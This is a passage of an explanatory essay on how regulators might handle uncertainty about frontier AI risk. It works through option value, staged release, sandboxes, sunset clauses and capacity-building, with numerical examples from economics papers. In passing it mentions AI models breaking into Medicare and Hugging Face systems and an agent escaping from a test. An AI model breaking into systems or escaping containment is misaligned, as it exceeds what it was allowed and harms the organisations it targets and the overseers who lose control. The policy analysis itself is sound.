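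The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticise for demanding strong evidence before highly committal policies. He also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the advice that Newsom had requested after his veto. In it, he and his colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that have already happened, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence.

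One proposal, based on the principle "trust but verify", is to give legal protection to outside researchers who test models. A researcher who probes a model without permission may lose access to it or face a lawsuit, so developers considerably influence who examines their products. With legal protection for researchers, a regulator could hear from people the developer did not choose.

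## Should a regulator wait for better evidence?

Tests, incident reports and outside research take time, and a regulator has to decide what developers may do in the meantime. It could impose restrictions that the evidence later shows were needless, or wait for evidence that comes too late to prevent harm.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being harmful. It will bring society 10 units of benefit a year if it is safe and cause a net loss of 30 units a year if it is harmful, so a year of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units on average. After one year, everyone will know whether the model is safe. A regulator that can still choose will then allow the model only if it is safe, so the second year is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 units on average.

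| | The decision is reversible | The decision is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| **Restrict now** | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If both decisions are reversible, the regulator should allow the model's release, which gains 10 units instead of 8. If only release is permanent, perhaps because thousands of people will have copied the model, the regulator should restrict it first, which gains 8 units instead of 4. If only restriction is permanent, perhaps because legislators never revisit their laws, release is far better, gaining 10 units instead of 0.

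The chance of harm is 20% in every case. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so both sides can use it to support their position. Opponents of early regulation say that laws are hard to repeal, and supporters say that some harms are impossible to repair.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the idea of a "real option" from finance to regulation. A company has a real option when it can make an investment later but does not have to, and this freedom is valuable when conditions are uncertain. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators can similarly act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. Like ICLE, Rinehart relies on existing law in the meantime. The paper counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents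 relevant to AI, and also points to existing powers to protect consumers and recall products.

Rinehart concedes that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will face, and thinks this is why some of them ask for federal legislation. This uncertainty might also lead a company to hold back a useful product, so waiting can have a chilling effect too.

ICLE also argues for forbearance on the ground that regulators can learn from products in use. A regulator that keeps them off the market may never find out whether its fears were justified. But it learns from products in use only if somebody records and reports what happens, and Australian officials knew nothing of the Medicare break-in until OpenAI wrote to them. Rinehart says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is a good argument for requiring developers to report incidents, although such a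 requirement is itself a regulation.

Waiting can also last longer than planned. ICLE's preferred precedent, the ban on safety rules for passengers on commercial spacecraft, was originally due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

### The case for acting early

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a wild area. Development was permanent, but the government could preserve the area now and develop it later. They showed that a government that expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop, even if it is indifferent to risk. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits the value of being able to change the decision later.

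In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied similar reasoning to the precautionary principle. They found that the prospect of better science can justify either more or less caution today, depending on people's attitude to risk, because a society that expects to learn also expects to respond better later. Irreversible damage strengthens the case for caution.

When a regulator wrongly permits a harmful activity, society suffers the harm and also loses the chance to decide later with better tests. Kaivanto includes this loss in the cost of a false negative. Suppose a false positive costs 10 units and a false negative costs 20, so that restricting the activity breaks even at a 33% probability of harm (10/30). If the lost chance is worth 5 units, the threshold falls to 10/35, or 29%. If the restriction is hard to lift, adding 5 units to the cost of a false positive instead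 would raise the threshold to 15/35, or 43%.

### Does the evidence come from use or from the laboratory?

In the example above, everyone learns the truth after a year whatever the regulator does. Gans shows how much depends on that assumption. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommended slower adoption of AI based on a model in which evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm is discovered only through use and a wider release makes discovery more likely.

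Suppose the numbers are the same, but only use produces evidence, and a full release for one year is certain to reveal any harm. If p is the chance of harm, the first year is worth 10 − 40p. If release is reversible, the second year is worth 10 × (1 − p), because the regulator withdraws a harmful model. The total is above zero if p is below 40%. If nobody could learn anything, release would be worthwhile only if p were below 25%. Between 25% and 40%, the regulator should accept an expected loss in the first year to learn whether the model is harmful.

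If release is permanent, a partial release may be best. With a 20% chance of harm, releasing the model to everyone at once is worth 4 units over two years. Holding it back for a year is worth only 2, because the regulator learns nothing by waiting. Releasing it to two-thirds of users is worth about 4.7, because the regulator can still withhold it from the other third if harm appears.

The table shows how Gans expects learning to change the best speed of adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns. An optimist here is a regulator that expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

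| | Release is reversible | Release is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence comes from use** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| **Evidence comes from the laboratory** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Regulators can learn about some effects of frontier AI from laboratory tests and about others from use. Experts can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice about pathogens. For learning from use, Gans gives the example of education, where AI might discourage students or give them new ways to learn, and it would be hard to tell which from a laboratory test. A regulator could therefore reasonably hold a model back until it has passed tests for dangerous abilities, and then learn about its social effects from use.

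Gans focuses mainly on familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, damage grows in proportion to use, and society survives the damage and learns from it. Learning by doing works poorly when the first evidence might be a pandemic. The model also leaves out competition between countries and harm before release, such as an agent escaping from a test.

### When the developer is too optimistic

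Gans imagines a planner who chooses how fast society adopts AI. In practice developers set the pace, and they may bear little of the harm and consider it less likely than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study how to regulate such a developer in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

Economists often recommend charging a company for the harm it causes. Suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million, and the regulator estimates a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer puts the chance at 0.1%, it expects to pay only $10 million, so it goes ahead. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, but to set the right tax it would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

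Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage procedure solves this problem. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer will include as many trial users as the regulator allows.

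Larger trials are more likely to produce information, but each extra user adds less to that chance. In the model, a trial with n users produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If κ is 10 million and α is one-half, a trial with 100,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 400,000 has a 20% chance. The regulator should enlarge the trial until the value of the added chance no longer exceeds the expected harm from the extra users.

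This solution works only if the product can be withdrawn. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues would permit products that look beneficial on average and forbid the rest. Their answer is more rigid than Gans's because it leaves the regulator no later decision, whereas Gans lets the regulator withhold the product from people who do not have it yet.

They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and blocks a safe product, they count the false positive as a success. Their model has one developer and one country, and harm comes only from use, so it can't be used to decide what to do about a break-in during internal testing or a rival abroad that skips the trial.

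### A limit that moves with the evidence

A developer usually knows more about its technology than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer is learning or how much risk the developer will accept. In their model, development is irreversible, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer is less cautious than the regulator.

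One proposal is a hard limit on how far the developer may go, with no special tax or subsidy below it. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own evidence changes. The developer is less cautious than the regulator, so if it stops before the limit, it must have seen evidence that would have made the regulator want to stop too. At the limit, the developer must stop however confident it has become, because the regulator cannot tell whether that confidence is justified.

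The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is harmful, and that each stage of development would reveal the harm 30% of the time. After one, two and three stages without an accident, the chance of harm falls to about 15%, 11% and 8%. The stakes rise at each stage, so the developer will continue only if the chance is below 16%, then 12%, then 9%. The regulator would require it to be below 8%, then 6%, then 4%. The developer therefore has a reason to continue at every stage, though a regulator with the same information would stop each time.

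Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this is the worst case under a wide class of rules, including some taxes. Without a hard limit, the worst possible loss is unbounded if the potential harm grows much faster than the potential benefit. (They call developing a harmful technology a false positive, but an antitrust lawyer would call it a false negative.) They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience, and their result is a reply that a developer can learn from experience and still go too far.

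A rule designed for the worst case may give up large benefits if the worst case is unlikely. Koh and Sanguanmoo defend a type of rule but do not say where to set the limit. They accept that regulators can set limits too strictly or too loosely, and they leave politics and international coordination for later work. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the developer has gone, and it is easier to count patients in a drug trial than to measure an AI model's abilities.

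### Capability grows while the evidence comes in

None of these models specifies how many months a period lasts, which matters a great deal for frontier AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

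Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. If a safety study takes a year from its first test to publication, the models it describes have time horizons about a tenth as long as those of the newest models. At that rate, time horizons grew by about 70% in the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

Progress may be speeding up. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also judged that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the change.

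However, a time horizon does not measure danger. Kinniment and colleagues used mostly software tasks, and a model that can work alone for twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster. Progress is also uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Regulators therefore cannot yet rely on AI to design the safety tests they lack.

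Rapid progress in AI weakens the case for waiting until the evidence is complete, because by then the evidence will be about old models. It also weakens the case for writing detailed rules now, since they will go out of date just as quickly. Both problems are smaller for rules that apply when a model gains a particular ability, or that officials review with each new generation of models.

### Information duties and sandboxes

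Several measures let a regulator intervene a little while it learns. Each needs triggers, which are observations that would lead the regulator to tighten or relax its control. The table lists some possible triggers.

| Measure | Tighten if | Relax if |
|---|---|---|
| Information duty | Reports reveal a serious incident or a dangerous new ability | Several years of reports have changed no decision |
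| Sandbox | The trial harms users or outsiders | The product meets targets set in advance |
| Staged release | The model leaks, or attackers begin to use it | Defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find |
| Temporary order | The developer fails the test named in the order | The developer passes, or the order expires |
| Sunset clause | A review finds harms that the law misses | A review finds that the law no longer prevents much harm |
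| Radical optionality | Officials find a danger that existing powers cannot address | The danger recedes and the powers remain unused |

An information duty has option value only if something it might reveal would change the regulator's decision. Even then, it can fail if the evidence is ambiguous and each side interprets it to suit itself. A regulator can reduce that problem by announcing in advance which findings would lead to which measures.

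In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on a small scale for a limited time while officials watch. The UK's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some version of it. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit AI with a specific purpose, because the regulator can list what might go wrong and the small scale limits the harm from a mistake. That makes it reasonable to wait and monitor the product instead of banning or approving it immediately. The regulator can't make such a list for a general-purpose model, because some users will be careless or malicious, and people may combine the model with other tools in ways nobody foresaw.

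Limiting the number of users also reduces harm less in AI than in finance. If 500 customers try a new savings product, they can lose only what they put into it, but one of 500 people trying a powerful AI model could use it to harm millions. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no public users. A sandbox could still work for one application of a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice.

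Sandboxes can also make regulators too friendly to the firms they supervise. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who found that some financial regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" of the innovations they selected, and had helped harmful products such as predatory loans spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain this with their model, in which firms that the regulator subsidises inside the sandbox have less reason to stop when they see bad news.

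### Staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, an AI model skilled at finding security flaws, before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the limited trial in their model. They remark that many people had thought it implausible that a firm would restrict a product in order to learn about risks to society.

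Early access can also give defenders a head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can repair some flaws before the attack begins. Legal liability for a breach encourages the bank to use that time well.

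Making the bank pay for all the damage is not always best. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry to attack, and the bank's extra spending on defence may then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start justifies stronger liability, because the bank can do more before the attacker gets access to the model. The best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it immediately, depending on how much society would lose by delaying wider access.

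Suppose a bank's software has 1,000 flaws, and each week that an AI model is delayed, the bank repairs a fifth of those that remain. The bank repairs about 890 flaws in the first ten weeks but only about 95 in the next ten. Everyone else loses roughly the same amount from each week of delay, so at some point the model should become available.

Gans derives these results for a case in which the bank starts with few flaws. The head start lasts only until the attacker has a comparable tool, which could happen if someone steals the model or a rival developer releases a similar one. A trial among trusted partners also provides little evidence about misuse, since those partners are not the people most likely to misuse the model. If the developer chooses its partners, large companies may get protection and a commercial advantage that smaller competitors do not.

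### Orders and laws that expire

A temporary order delays one model for a fixed period or until it passes a named test. The regulator has to justify any extension, so a mistaken order ends by itself. The order achieves little if the period is too short to complete the test. At the current rate of growth, the time horizons of competitors' models would increase by nearly 80% during a 90-day order, and a careful developer could lose its place in the market as a result.

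A sunset clause makes a whole law lapse unless legislators renew it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the default for new technologies. It also warns that companies may react to regulation by evading it or campaigning against it, so governments should prepare to cope with harms as well as prevent them.

A sunset clause can end a useful law because legislators cannot agree to renew it, whereas political deadlock normally keeps even outdated laws in force. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004, ten years after it began. Automatic expiry suits rules whose main risk is becoming obsolete. For severe and irreversible dangers, it would be better to require a review but keep the law in force until legislators act.

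### Building capacity before deciding

Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes "radical optionality", a strategy developed with Christoph Winter. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while they built the ability to regulate well later. They would start with reporting duties, transparency and whistleblower protections. They would also hire AI experts, encourage developers to improve their security, support independent evaluators and avoid overriding state laws too early or too broadly. Bullock cites as an example the UK's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

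Extra regulatory capacity is an option in the financial sense, because the government pays now to be able to act later. If that capacity costs $200 million a year and would prevent 5% of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth the price when the yearly chance of the loss is above 0.4%. A government that waits without paying for capacity may later have the legal right to act but nobody who knows what to do.

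Bullock expects objections from both sides. People who think the danger is already clear will want restrictions now, and he replies that his proposal is still better than the status quo. Libertarians may fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock cannot promise that it won't, but argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a competent regulator than an improvised one.

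The capacity could also come under political control. A reader replying to Bullock's essay points to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president dismiss the heads of the FTC at will. A president who disliked the evidence could replace the officials responsible for acting on it.

Bullock admits that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to justify stronger regulation. Legislators could write triggers into the law, such as a model passing a specified test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. That would make it harder for officials to act too early and for companies to persuade them to wait too long. But triggers cover only foreseen dangers, so officials would still need some power to act on others. That power would carry some risk of their acting against a developer whose model is safe.
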